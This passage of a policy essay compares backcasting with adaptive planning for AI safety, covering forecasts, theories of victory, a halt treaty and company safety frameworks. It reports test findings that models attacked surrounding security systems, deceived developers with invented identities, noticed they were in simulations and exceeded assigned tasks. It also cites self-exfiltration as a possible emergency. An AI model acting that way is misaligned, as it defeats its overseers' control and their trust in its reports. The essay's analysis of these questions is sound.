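| AI scores 85% on a test of fixing software faults (*AI 2027*) | Mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion (*AI 2027*) | 2025 | About $20 billion |
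| AI writes 90% of code (AI Forecast Ledger) | 2025 | Not reached |

The last prediction was Amodei's. It failed as a forecast about all code, but it was off by less than a year for the leading companies. By September 2026 Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's own code, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026).

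*AI 2027* did better than most. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised this to about 75 per cent. Most of the events it described were happening on schedule. By November, METR's estimate implied that AI was speeding up research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. But Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, and some of the quantities, such as how much AI speeds up researchers, are estimates.

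Even careful forecasters have repeatedly had to move their dates. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, report that Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, barely changed their forecasts and felt "somewhat more confident". Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, then gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Three months later the whole group expected it in 2027. They were right to respond to new evidence, but anyone who had built a plan on the August forecast would have had to bring its deadlines forward by at least a year. Others were surprised too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up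 of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Planners who work backward still need to know what is feasible, so being unable to predict isn't enough reason to use backcasting. Robinson's "recipe for people who hate to predict" could be read as saying that it is. Lovins could estimate how much energy the country might save because engineers had measured insulation and engines. Somebody working back from safe superintelligence has no such measurements. Researchers who expected AI to take until 2054 to solve a famous maths problem would have ruled out steps that were possible within two years.

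Forward planners face this problem too, because they need signposts they can measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. METR also thinks Anthropic's July models may have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If so, the models reached a trigger without the company recognising it.

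Weak forecasts are therefore a reason to distrust dates in either kind of plan. The order of events may be easier to predict than their timing. *AI 2027*, for example, was more accurate about what would happen than about how quickly. A backcast can use this by tying its milestones to AI capabilities instead of calendar years.

### What people mean by human control

In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should. She also cited Amodei's remark that in "life-critical" cases people would want to hand decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected any "handover" of society, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted people to have "agency over the future".

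Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as wanting AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He opposes letting AI govern, but thinks people should often let it drive a car or design a cancer drug, because this would save many lives.

All three men therefore favour human control in some sense, but their agreement is mostly about wording. Their differences are clearer when they are asked, as one would ask about any distant goal, which specific outcomes would count as success. In 2024 Amodei described one possible future economy in which AI shares out most of the world's income by rules derived from human values. Wang seems unlikely to accept that, though his remark about a handover does not settle the matter. Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium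 on superintelligence research*, wants Britain to lead a pause on building superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public clearly supports it, while the companies are still racing to build it.

Britain is trying to get governments to agree on something more definite. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on them to accept that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain chairs in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

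- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, used for science and medicine and kept from bad actors.

This end state is defined by conditions, like The Natural Step's account of sustainability, and has similar strengths and weaknesses. Governments that want very different futures could sign it, but it has no dates yet, and each signatory could interpret "control" in its own way. The guardrails on reporting and inspection are concrete enough to work back from, since a country can list the laws and inspectors it would need. The requirement that AI do what people want is harder to work back from because, according to the institute, nobody knows how to ensure this.

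Backcasting requires an agreed goal, and people do not currently agree on one for advanced AI. They seem to agree more about which failures to avoid, since none of the people discussed here defends a future in which AI takes power that nobody chose to give it. Planners could start by working back from that failure.

### How many developers would have to follow one plan

In the days around his announcement, Burnham spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, and planned to speak to Altman. If a plan needed only their three companies, few parties would have to agree to it.

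It would need more than that because of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Suppose the best of them is three months behind the best closed models available to the public. If the three companies stopped and open-weight developers kept up their pace, then three months later anyone could download a model as good as those closed models.

The real delay might be longer, because the leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released, and open-weight developers may find it harder to advance without closed models to learn from. But open-weight developers work in several countries, and no government has authority over all of them. No one can recall a model once people have copied it, so a rule agreed after its release would come too late for that model.

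Governments have more control over chips. Nvidia stopped sending AI chips to four South-East Asian countries in November 2026 after the United States tightened its rules, according to AI Forecast Ledger. One government can therefore influence developers far outside its borders, although its control is incomplete, since there are banned chips in Chinese data centres. Chip rules can slow some developers down, which is useful to a planner who needs time, but they can't make developers pursue a shared goal. They give a planner much less authority than Dutch ministries or a national heating programme could count on.

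For now, AI does not meet the condition that someone can steer toward the goal. A company can still make a backcast for its own models, and a government can make one for the developers within its reach. If open-weight models trail closed ones by three months, a plan to keep a dangerous capability out of open-weight models would have to bind their developers within three months of the capability appearing in a public closed model. In the heating example, parliament took two years just to pass a law.

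## AI strategies that start from a good outcome

Several groups have described a good outcome for AI and asked what would have to come before it, even though nobody can yet make every AI developer follow one plan. They do this partly because they think people who try to prevent each AI disaster separately will hinder one another.

### Why preventing failures may not be enough

Suppose one group fears that terrorists will use AI to design weapons, so it wants a few closely guarded companies to keep the best models to themselves. Another group fears those companies will become too powerful, so it wants developers to publish their models. Each measure makes the other group's problem worse. If the two groups first agreed on a future in which neither terrorists nor a few executives had too much power, they might look for a policy that serves both aims, such as guarded models under public oversight.

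Convergence Analysis, a research group, made the general argument for starting from a good outcome in a 2024 post, *AI governance needs a theory of victory*. A theory of victory, a term from military strategy, is a description of a successful outcome and an account of how to reach it. The group thinks it is generally easier to bring about one outcome than to avoid several. It compares this to chess, where beginners can learn one sound arrangement of their pieces, the London System, instead of memorising every trap. But the London System is a way to open a game, so the comparison supports making robust first moves more than it supports starting from the end.

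Another reason to describe success is that it exposes gaps in people's work. For example, someone who works only on making AI obey its owner may never ask what the owner should be allowed to order. A weaker argument is that people need only one route to success, whereas they have to avoid every way AI can go wrong. It is weaker because a route to success has to avoid all those failures too. A worldwide ban on advanced AI would not count as success if it started a nuclear war.

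### Three theories of victory

Convergence Analysis defines success as "existential security", a state in which the risk of AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe stays negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough that people can plan their future carefully. The group also wants people to keep their options open. It discusses three ways to reach existential security but does not choose between them.

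- **A moratorium.** Countries agree not to develop AI beyond a certain threshold. This removes the danger directly, and they can lift it later, but they would need unprecedented cooperation to control access to chips.
- **An "AI Leviathan".** A single well-controlled AI system, or an agency that uses one, enforces limits on everyone else. This makes enforcement easier, but only if its builders can control it, and they may be unable to correct a mistake in its design.
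- **Defensive acceleration.** Governments promote technologies that protect people, such as better cybersecurity, ahead of those that help attackers. Companies have little incentive to cooperate, and it is often hard to tell in advance which kind a technology will be.

These theories call for different actions now. A strict moratorium would stop work on the advanced AI that a Leviathan needs. Defensive acceleration, however, could accompany a moratorium, and Convergence Analysis suspects it would work better that way than alone. Planners without a clear favourite can start with steps that support several theories, such as raising public awareness of the risks.

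Convergence Analysis compares these proposals with early plans for nuclear weapons. In 1945 the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States use its temporary monopoly to make other countries disarm. Albert Einstein wanted a world government because he found both a preventive war and a world of nuclear-armed states intolerable. The monopoly lasted four years, and other countries then built nuclear weapons. Convergence Analysis does not consider this outcome secure, since deterrence relies on leaders behaving rationally. That is fair, but the case also shows that planners can misjudge which outcomes people can live with, since people have lived with this one for 80 years so far.

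### How much of the future to describe

Existential security is a minimum condition that rules out bad futures but leaves open what people do with a safe one. Convergence Analysis makes it more precise by requiring an "expected time to failure" of several hundred or several thousand years. If the risk is the same every year, an expected time of 300 years means a 1 in 300 chance of catastrophe each year, or 28 per cent over a century. Even an expected time of 1,000 years leaves a risk of almost 10 per cent per century. Few people would call either risk negligible, so the standard needs to be stricter.

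In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the *AI 2027* forecast, published a detailed scenario called *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A. It calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act together to delay it until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the reasoning is that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. In *A short summary of AI 2040*, the United States pays a "Citizen's Dividend" as unemployment rises, and countries keep AI progress reversible, partly through "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". People hand over control once they are certain that the AI systems are fully aligned, meaning that the systems reliably pursue the goals people intend.

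That ending is close to the handover that Alexandr Wang of Meta rejected in November. A vaguer condition, such as "AI stays safe", would have hidden this disagreement. A detailed ending also gives people something to compare other proposals with. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the scenario, calls Plan A a floor. When a politician proposes a ban on data centres or a retraining programme, voters can ask what eventual outcome the politician expects and whether it is as good as Plan A.

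The details are also likely to be wrong. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, describes the scenario as halfway between science fiction and a draft treaty and predicts that the real future will be harder for people to understand. One reader of the announcement objected that the scenario seems to require political leaders to share safety researchers' view of AI by 2028, and asked why the US government never takes over the AI companies, a move that might be popular with voters. The dates may also be too late, since some of the people behind the scenario now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

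The philosopher William MacAskill proposes an approach between backcasting and forward adaptive planning. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he uses "viatopia" to mean an intermediate stage that puts society "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. He compares this to lost hikers climbing to higher ground to look around before they know where to go. A society at this stage might have material abundance, very little risk of catastrophe, ways to avoid war, and institutions that help good arguments win over time.

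MacAskill rejects planning for a perfect society because each generation's utopias have appalled later generations. He also rejects what Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering", in which people fix the most urgent problem and then the next. He argues that many huge problems will arise at once during the AI transition, and that people will need a way to decide between curing diseases sooner and slowing down to become wiser and safer.

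Viatopia does not settle the choice between abundance and safety either, since both are on his list. Two other items on the list, which he offers as provisional, also conflict. He wants to keep many futures possible, but he also wants viatopia's institutions to be hard to overturn, which rules some futures out. Planners would need to say which institutions deserve that protection before they could work back from viatopia.

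Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, uses "waystations" for narrower intermediate goals on the path to safe superintelligence, such as a global pause or AI systems that can do alignment research. These are easier to plan for, because observers can tell whether a pause is in force but might never agree on whether society is on track for a near-best future.

Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely on AI risk, simplifies planning with "nearcasting", which assumes that the decisive events happen in a world much like today's. Planners can then reason about companies, governments and training methods they know. In *Success without dignity*, a nearcast in which people avoid catastrophe, he compares training an AI by judging only the outcome of a long task with training it by supervising each step. He thinks judging outcomes leaves more room to reward deception by mistake. When he wrote, training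 on the outcomes of long tasks was unwieldy, but developers have since made it routine. A nearcast is therefore useful mainly while its picture of the present is accurate, which in AI may be only a year or two.

### Whether planners need to know the best outcome

Philosophers have debated a similar question in the theory of justice. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues that people can rank two options without knowing the best one, just as they can tell which of two mountains is higher without having heard of Everest. Knowing the best option also may not help them rank the others. Someone who likes red wine best might still prefer white to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is closer to red.

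A. John Simmons replied in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010) that which of two lesser peaks is higher matters conclusively only if both lie on equally feasible paths to the highest one. A climber who always goes uphill may end up on a small hill and have to come down. In politics, coming down could mean repealing a popular law or breaking up an institution that people now depend on.

On Sen's view, the US government can decide whether to help AI companies protect their models from foreign spies by comparing helping with not helping. A thief could use a stolen model to attack hospitals or design weapons, and nobody could get every copy back. Protection is therefore better than no protection, and the government can conclude this without first deciding what 2040 should look like.

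Simmons would ask what outcome the protection leads to. Moving AI training into secret military sites would make theft harder, but it would also make it harder for China to check that America is keeping a promise to stop. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as an open question whether some security measures are harmful because they reduce what countries can see of one another's projects. Secret sites help a government that wants to win a race, but a government that wants an international halt may have to undo the move.

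The government could also protect the models but declare where the data centres are and let inspectors in. Sen's method can rank this third option above the other two. But a planner who looked only at the risk of theft would have had no reason to think of inspectors; the idea came from considering a possible halt. Comparing options is enough to choose between them, as Sen argues, provided the comparison includes the later options each step would close off. Planners need some destination in mind to notice those later options, as Simmons argues.

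His argument is hard to apply literally to AI, because nobody knows which outcome is best. A practical substitute is to consider several possible outcomes and look for steps that would be a mistake for most of them. Protecting models from theft suits a halt, a national project and defensive acceleration, while hiding the data centres suits only a country that intends to race.

### Working back from a worldwide halt

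Barnett and Scher wrote their agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. They think building superintelligence soon would by default lead to human extinction, and they want countries to halt dangerous AI development until researchers have good reason to think it is safe. They describe the agenda's stages from first to last, but each one is included because a later one depends on it.

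| What must be true | Why it is needed | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers have justified confidence that advanced AI will not cause a catastrophe | Countries can then lift the halt | AI researchers |
| A moratorium lasts for years or decades | Researchers do not yet have even a theoretical roadmap to a solution | Every country that could build advanced AI |
| A short pause holds for months or years | The monitoring for a long moratorium will not be ready at once | The United States, and China too unless the US lead is large |
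| An "Off Switch" exists, meaning the laws, institutions and technology to stop dangerous AI | Governments cannot stop projects that they cannot find or forbid | Governments and chip companies |
| Decision makers want an Off Switch | Nobody else can build one | Political leaders |

An emergency, such as an AI that copies itself out of its developer's control, might trigger the pause. Governments would first have to contain that system.

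*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty to carry out the halt. The treaty would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, slightly fewer than several well-known models had already used. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored building.

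The treaty's deadlines for finding chips are a good example of working backward. The calculations assume that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so one can easily work out how soon a hidden cluster could complete a forbidden run.

| H100 chips in the cluster | Time to complete a forbidden run | Deadline for finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
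| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The largest clusters could break the rule within hours, but they are the hardest to hide because they use as much power as a small city.

The same kind of reasoning explains why Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, which they admit is normally a bad idea. A treaty that limited only chips would not last for decades, because better methods reduce the computing needed for a given capability. They cite an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third each year. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 100, and 3⁴ is 81, so after a little over four years at that rate, a run too small to need approval could produce what a forbidden run produces today. At twice that pace, it would take about two years.

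The milestone at the bottom of the list, agreement from key decision makers, is the weakest, and Barnett and Scher themselves call it the most difficult hurdle. Scher and colleagues sketch one hypothetical route. America and China begin with a joint declaration and some sharing of information, then set up secure communication channels and tell each other about large training runs. After that they negotiate a ban on such runs. The early steps are plausible, but nothing in the sketch explains why two rivals that have agreed to notify each other of large training runs would then agree to stop them.

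Scher and colleagues expect the political will to appear once leaders understand the danger, but their own evidence makes this doubtful. They quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei as giving a 10 to 25 per cent chance of a civilisation-scale disaster, yet his company has kept building more capable models. They attribute such behaviour to a collective action problem, in which each developer expects the others to carry on. If so, the missing milestone is giving each side a reason to believe the other would stop too, which explaining the risk better will not do. Scher and colleagues also estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into a pause by the United States alone, so the United States could not easily stop first.

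Solving alignment may be harder still, but a halt could in principle last as long as that takes. The political agreement has a deadline because the treaty is meant to stop progress before AI can automate AI research. After that, governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. If METR is right that AI already accounts for most of Anthropic's acceleration, the plan may need those more invasive controls from the start, which would make agreement harder to reach.

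Enforcement could also cause a war, one of the disasters the plan is meant to prevent. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under a halt as low, but the draft treaty allows narrowly targeted airstrikes, as a last resort, against anyone who builds superintelligence. The low rating is reasonable only if nearly every country able to build it has joined willingly.

### What became of the plan from 2024

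*Have we already lost?* (April 2026) looks back at an earlier theory of victory. A researcher posted the piece in three parts on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI safety. As the researcher remembers it, the plan in mid-2024 had three steps.

Safety advocates would first gain time, mainly by getting companies to promise to hold back models that tests showed were dangerous. They would then get useful research out of fairly powerful AI systems. They could improvise methods for aligning or controlling these systems, as long as the methods worked on models able to double or triple researchers' productivity. Finally, people would use this research to develop technical and policy solutions. The plan assumed that nobody could halt AI in the near future and that people could not solve alignment in time without AI's help. Its supporters put much of their effort into Anthropic, tests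 of dangerous capabilities and practical methods of control.

The plan was least detailed in its last step. The author thinks people put the least effort into that step, and that many hoped to "wing it". Planners using backcasting would have started there and asked what a policy solution would look like, who would adopt it and how long they would need.

The first step went badly. In the second part of *Have we already lost?*, the author, who helped write the original proposal for such promises, no longer expects them to hold. Other companies adopted looser policies than Anthropic's, and Anthropic later relaxed its own. There was also less time than the plan required, since by early 2026 the author could not rule out that coding would be almost completely automated by 2028. The more ambitious research programmes, including attempts to work out how models function internally, had not produced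 major results. The US administration was openly opposed to "AI Safety" and had antagonised allies whose cooperation the plan might need.

*Have we already lost?* still concludes that the answer is no. According to its third part, improvised methods of control kept working on more capable models than some people had expected. Anthropic was competing with OpenAI despite having fewer chips, though many had doubted in 2024 that it could. The American public remained sceptical of AI, mostly because of concerns about jobs and electricity.

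Later evidence suggests that the steps are happening in the wrong order, with powerful research help arriving before anyone had secured the time to use it carefully. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, far more than the two- or threefold gain the plan called for.

Readers disputed parts of this account. One called the author's claim that the AI safety community no longer really existed independently of Anthropic an exaggeration, because there are many other AI safety organisations. Another comment pointed out that technical researchers elsewhere do face a serious handicap, since many worrying behaviours do not appear in small models. A reader of the third part took little comfort in the good behaviour of current models, because it was also consistent with forecasts in which the danger comes later.

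A reader of the first part objected that this had been "the Constellation Plan", after a research centre in Berkeley, and that other people had worked to keep different plans possible. The reader also questioned the author's definition of losing as disaster becoming likely and "outside of our control". Governments or companies might still steer events after safety researchers no longer could. This objection matters to anyone writing a theory of victory, because a plan can fail for the group that made it while other people still have time to act.

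## AI strategies that start from the present and revise

The first step of the 2024 plan depended on companies promising to hold back models that tests showed were dangerous. Those promises are part of the companies' safety frameworks, which set out the stronger safeguards a company will adopt if its models reach more dangerous capabilities. The frameworks cover a company's next steps rather than describing a good final outcome, and companies expect to revise them.

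### Safety frameworks as adaptive plans

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. When Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy, it explained that the original was built on "if-then" commitments. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company had to protect it better against misuse and theft. This is a forward adaptive plan with capabilities as signposts and thresholds as triggers.

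The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one concerns AI that automates research. The last one has all the parts of an adaptive plan:

| Part of the plan | Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research |
|---|---|
| Signpost | How fast the overall capabilities of AI models are improving |
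| Trigger | Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate without AI's help, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason |
| Agreed response | Ambitious security research, records of all critical development work, alignment assessments, better internal tests of safeguards, and reports that outsiders review |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff in charge of the policy |

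Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

Doubling the rate of progress is demanding because yearly gains multiply. If computing power triples in a normal year and methods become three times as efficient, the total gain is ninefold. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold.

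Reaching this trigger obliges Anthropic to delay a model as needed in only two cases. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model that crosses the threshold. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one is containing the risk, and Anthropic isn't yet doing as well. It admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either case applies. The first will rarely apply when several developers are close together, and the second depends on companies knowing a lot about their rivals' safeguards. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but this postpones a decision that a trigger is supposed to settle in advance.

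### What happened at the triggers in 2026

OpenAI was the first of the two companies to announce that it had reached a major trigger that year. Its framework rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for instance, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. In early August, OpenAI could not rule out that its next model, Astra, met this threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did cross the threshold. It released Astra that month but limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

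OpenAI acted before it was sure, because preparation has to start before the danger arrives. An accident had also pushed it to act, when its agents broke into another company's systems while taking a test of hacking skill. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks afterwards to secure its own infrastructure.

It is less clear that the new safeguards were good enough. OpenAI set traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems when its assigned task was too hard. The previous model, with its usual safeguards off, tried to in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. Later that month Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own simulations and found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. It also invented identities to deceive software developers. Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so these results,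 like OpenAI's, may not show how it would behave elsewhere.

At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra update. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company had found high levels of deception and a tendency to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work to users.

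Giving up a release only weeks away is better evidence of restraint than a promise. But Jain's statement did not specify what result would have been good enough, so outsiders can't tell whether the company would apply the same standard next time. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agrees with the decision but objects that a private company made it. Some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic, and a company further behind might have released the model anyway.

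Anthropic's case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a trigger has been reached. In its August risk report, the company said leading indicators pointed to acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the private version, thought the public one understated the acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures. In the example above, that would be a gain of about 76-fold in a year, just short of the 81-fold gain needed to reach the threshold. METR also found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had more than one plausible interpretation. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the view that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July, though METR considered it plausible that it had.

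On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest model did not meet the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met it, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Both statements can be true, because the policy lets the company act on what it expects. This is sensible, since benchmark results show how productive researchers were some months earlier, and security work takes time. But Zinner points out that the filing doesn't say which models Anthropic has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, and Anthropic's redactions kept METR from sharing the forecasts it had seen. Outsiders therefore can't check these forecasts the way they could check a sea level.

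If the threshold was crossed by mid-July, Anthropic recognised it almost four months late. At twice the usual pace, that delay equals nearly eight months of ordinary progress. So far the trigger has produced few visible changes, and Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" in November. One planned response was partly in place by then. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways round its safeguards against biological weapons, almost three months ahead of schedule.

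### Learning or slippage

People who can revise a plan can also weaken it whenever it becomes inconvenient. One test of a revision is whether new evidence would have persuaded someone with nothing to gain from the change. A revision also deserves more suspicion if it comes just before a rule would have required a sacrifice.

Anthropic's policy has a public list of changes, which makes it easier to judge than most. The main ones are:

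| Date | Added | Removed or loosened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Full assessments every three months, now every six or after a large increase in computing |
| March 2025 | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes | The promise to define tests for the next safety level before reaching it |
| May 2025 | Nothing major | Protection of models against theft by sophisticated insiders |
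| February 2026 | Regular risk reports, public safety goals and some outside review | The promise to pause if safeguards were not ready |
| April 2026 | A trust that oversees the company can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Nothing major |
| July 2026 | Disclosure of every redaction in public reports | Access to unredacted reports for all regular staff, now at least 200 people |

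Some of the loosening looks like learning, since Anthropic found that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve the tests. The change of May 2025 is harder to judge. Anthropic argued that the biggest danger from models at that level was misuse by many people, not theft by a few employees. That may be right, but Anthropic made the change in the same month that it first put this level of protection into effect.

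The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped a commitment from its original policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause development if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: thresholds had proved ambiguous, governments had done little, and one company might be unable to meet the highest security standards alone. It cited biology as an example of the ambiguity. Its models passed the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to establish that it was high. A long laboratory trial might have settled the matter, but more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

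Anthropic also argued that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace of development. It could have nominally kept its old promise by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, and it deserves some credit for refusing to.

Critics said Anthropic had broken its word. PC Gamer quoted the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", which readers had taken as unconditional. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety but not to do anything that would interfere much with its business. They also ask why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep.

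The critics have the stronger argument about the pause. Anthropic did learn that its thresholds were ambiguous, but that is a reason to set them lower or measure better, and it doesn't make pausing less useful. Competition was not new information, since Anthropic already had rivals in 2023. In its current policy, Anthropic says it will try not to make its safety goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them", and the February rewrite would come close to failing that test. However, Anthropic made the change openly and, by its own account, before a situation had arisen in which it would have had to pause alone.

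Even changes meant as clarifications can matter. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that the research threshold would not be met if AI was speeding up progress but other factors were slowing it by as much. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect progress that feeds on itself, but the change took effect a week before the date by which METR thinks the company may have crossed the threshold. Outsiders could trust the result more easily if Anthropic applied both the old and new wording for a while and published both results.

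Governments revise their plans too. The European Union's AI Act was due to impose duties on most high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that an amendment had moved these duties to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The European Commission justified the delay by saying that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. Digital-rights groups called the wider package of changes a rollback of people's protections.

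The standards were late, and enforcing rules that nobody knew how to follow would have achieved little. But the amendment took effect only six days before the main deadline. When London's flood planners learned that approval would take longer, they moved the decision about the barrier ten years earlier. European legislators could have worked back from August 2026 to the latest date for finishing the standards, then added staff when the work fell behind. The new dates will be more believable if legislators plan for them this way.

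### Planning for failures nobody has predicted

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rely less on developers recognising danger in time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new methods even when the technology improves quickly. They think policymakers should aim for resilience, making society better able to withstand and recover from harm of any kind. They favour steps that help in many futures, such as reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening cyber defences.

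Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case rests on the claim that defences against misuse work best outside the model itself. An email provider can see that the same message has gone to thousands of strangers with a suspicious link, while the model that wrote it has no information about whether the sender is advertising shoes or stealing passwords. They also oppose restricting advanced AI to a few companies, because a failure at one could then affect everyone, and the companies would hold too much power.

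Resilience doesn't require agreement on when a threshold has been crossed, but it does require that defenders have enough time. If a dangerous hacking ability appears in a public closed model and freely downloadable models match it three months later, a hospital that takes six months to update its software is exposed for three months. OpenAI's decision to let defenders use Astra's strongest abilities first is a way to give them that time, but it relies on the kind of restriction that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. Resilience also does little against a disaster that leaves nobody to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such a disaster unlikely, so people who think it more likely will want more than resilience.

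Scenario planning lets planners choose steps without first settling such disagreements. Convergence Analysis, which also promotes theories of victory, recommends it because forecasts of AI are unreliable. In one tournament, skilled forecasters and AI experts argued for months about the risk of extinction, and their views barely converged. A scenario planner takes a few uncertain facts, combines their possible values, and checks how a policy would do in each combination.

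AI that matches people at most tasks might be five years away, 20 years away or not in sight, and making it safe might be easy, moderately hard or very hard, which gives nine possible futures. A government that trains inspectors now would benefit from having them if such AI is five years away, and could still use them if it takes 20. If it never comes, the government loses the money it spent on their salaries. A law that requires one particular test of today's models might work well for a decade if progress is slow, but could be out of date within a year if progress is fast.

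Most people who worry about AI would rather it came later, but considering its timing together with how hard it is to make safe can reverse that preference. If AI turns out to be easy to make safe, developing it earlier could lead to cures for diseases sooner.

The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Convergence Analysis describes one study that used 14 uncertain facts and produced more than 15 million possible futures. The researchers reduced these to four by asking experts what they expected, so the method relied on the kind of forecasts it was supposed to replace. Planners also need forecasts when a policy works in some futures and fails in others, because they have to judge which futures are more likely. Scenario planning is therefore most useful for finding the few steps that do well in almost every future, and for showing which questions are worth forecasting.

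### Whether the steps add up to success

The main objection to all these approaches is that a series of sensible steps may lead to a bad outcome. Suppose that AI developers release a total of 20 models a year, and that each release passes a careful review but still carries a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within ten years is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. Few people would accept that total risk, but no one would have to approve it, because each review covers only one release. Lovins made the same objection to planning one power station at a time.

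Defenders of the forward approach reply that nobody can describe the right end state yet. Anthropic says it can't specify in much detail which tests will show that future models have crossed a threshold, or what safeguards will then be needed. Its recommendations for the whole industry are meant to keep catastrophic risk "reliably low", which is close to an end state, but Anthropic doesn't say how low.

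The reply is a good reason not to fix the details of life in 2040, but not a reason to leave the total risk out of a plan. A regulator could cap the chance of catastrophe from all developers combined at 1 per cent over ten years without knowing what society will look like at the end. With 200 releases, each could carry a risk of at most about one in 20,000, which is 20 times stricter than the review in the example. No one can yet measure a risk that small in an AI model, so the regulator would have to demand wide safety margins or allow fewer releases.

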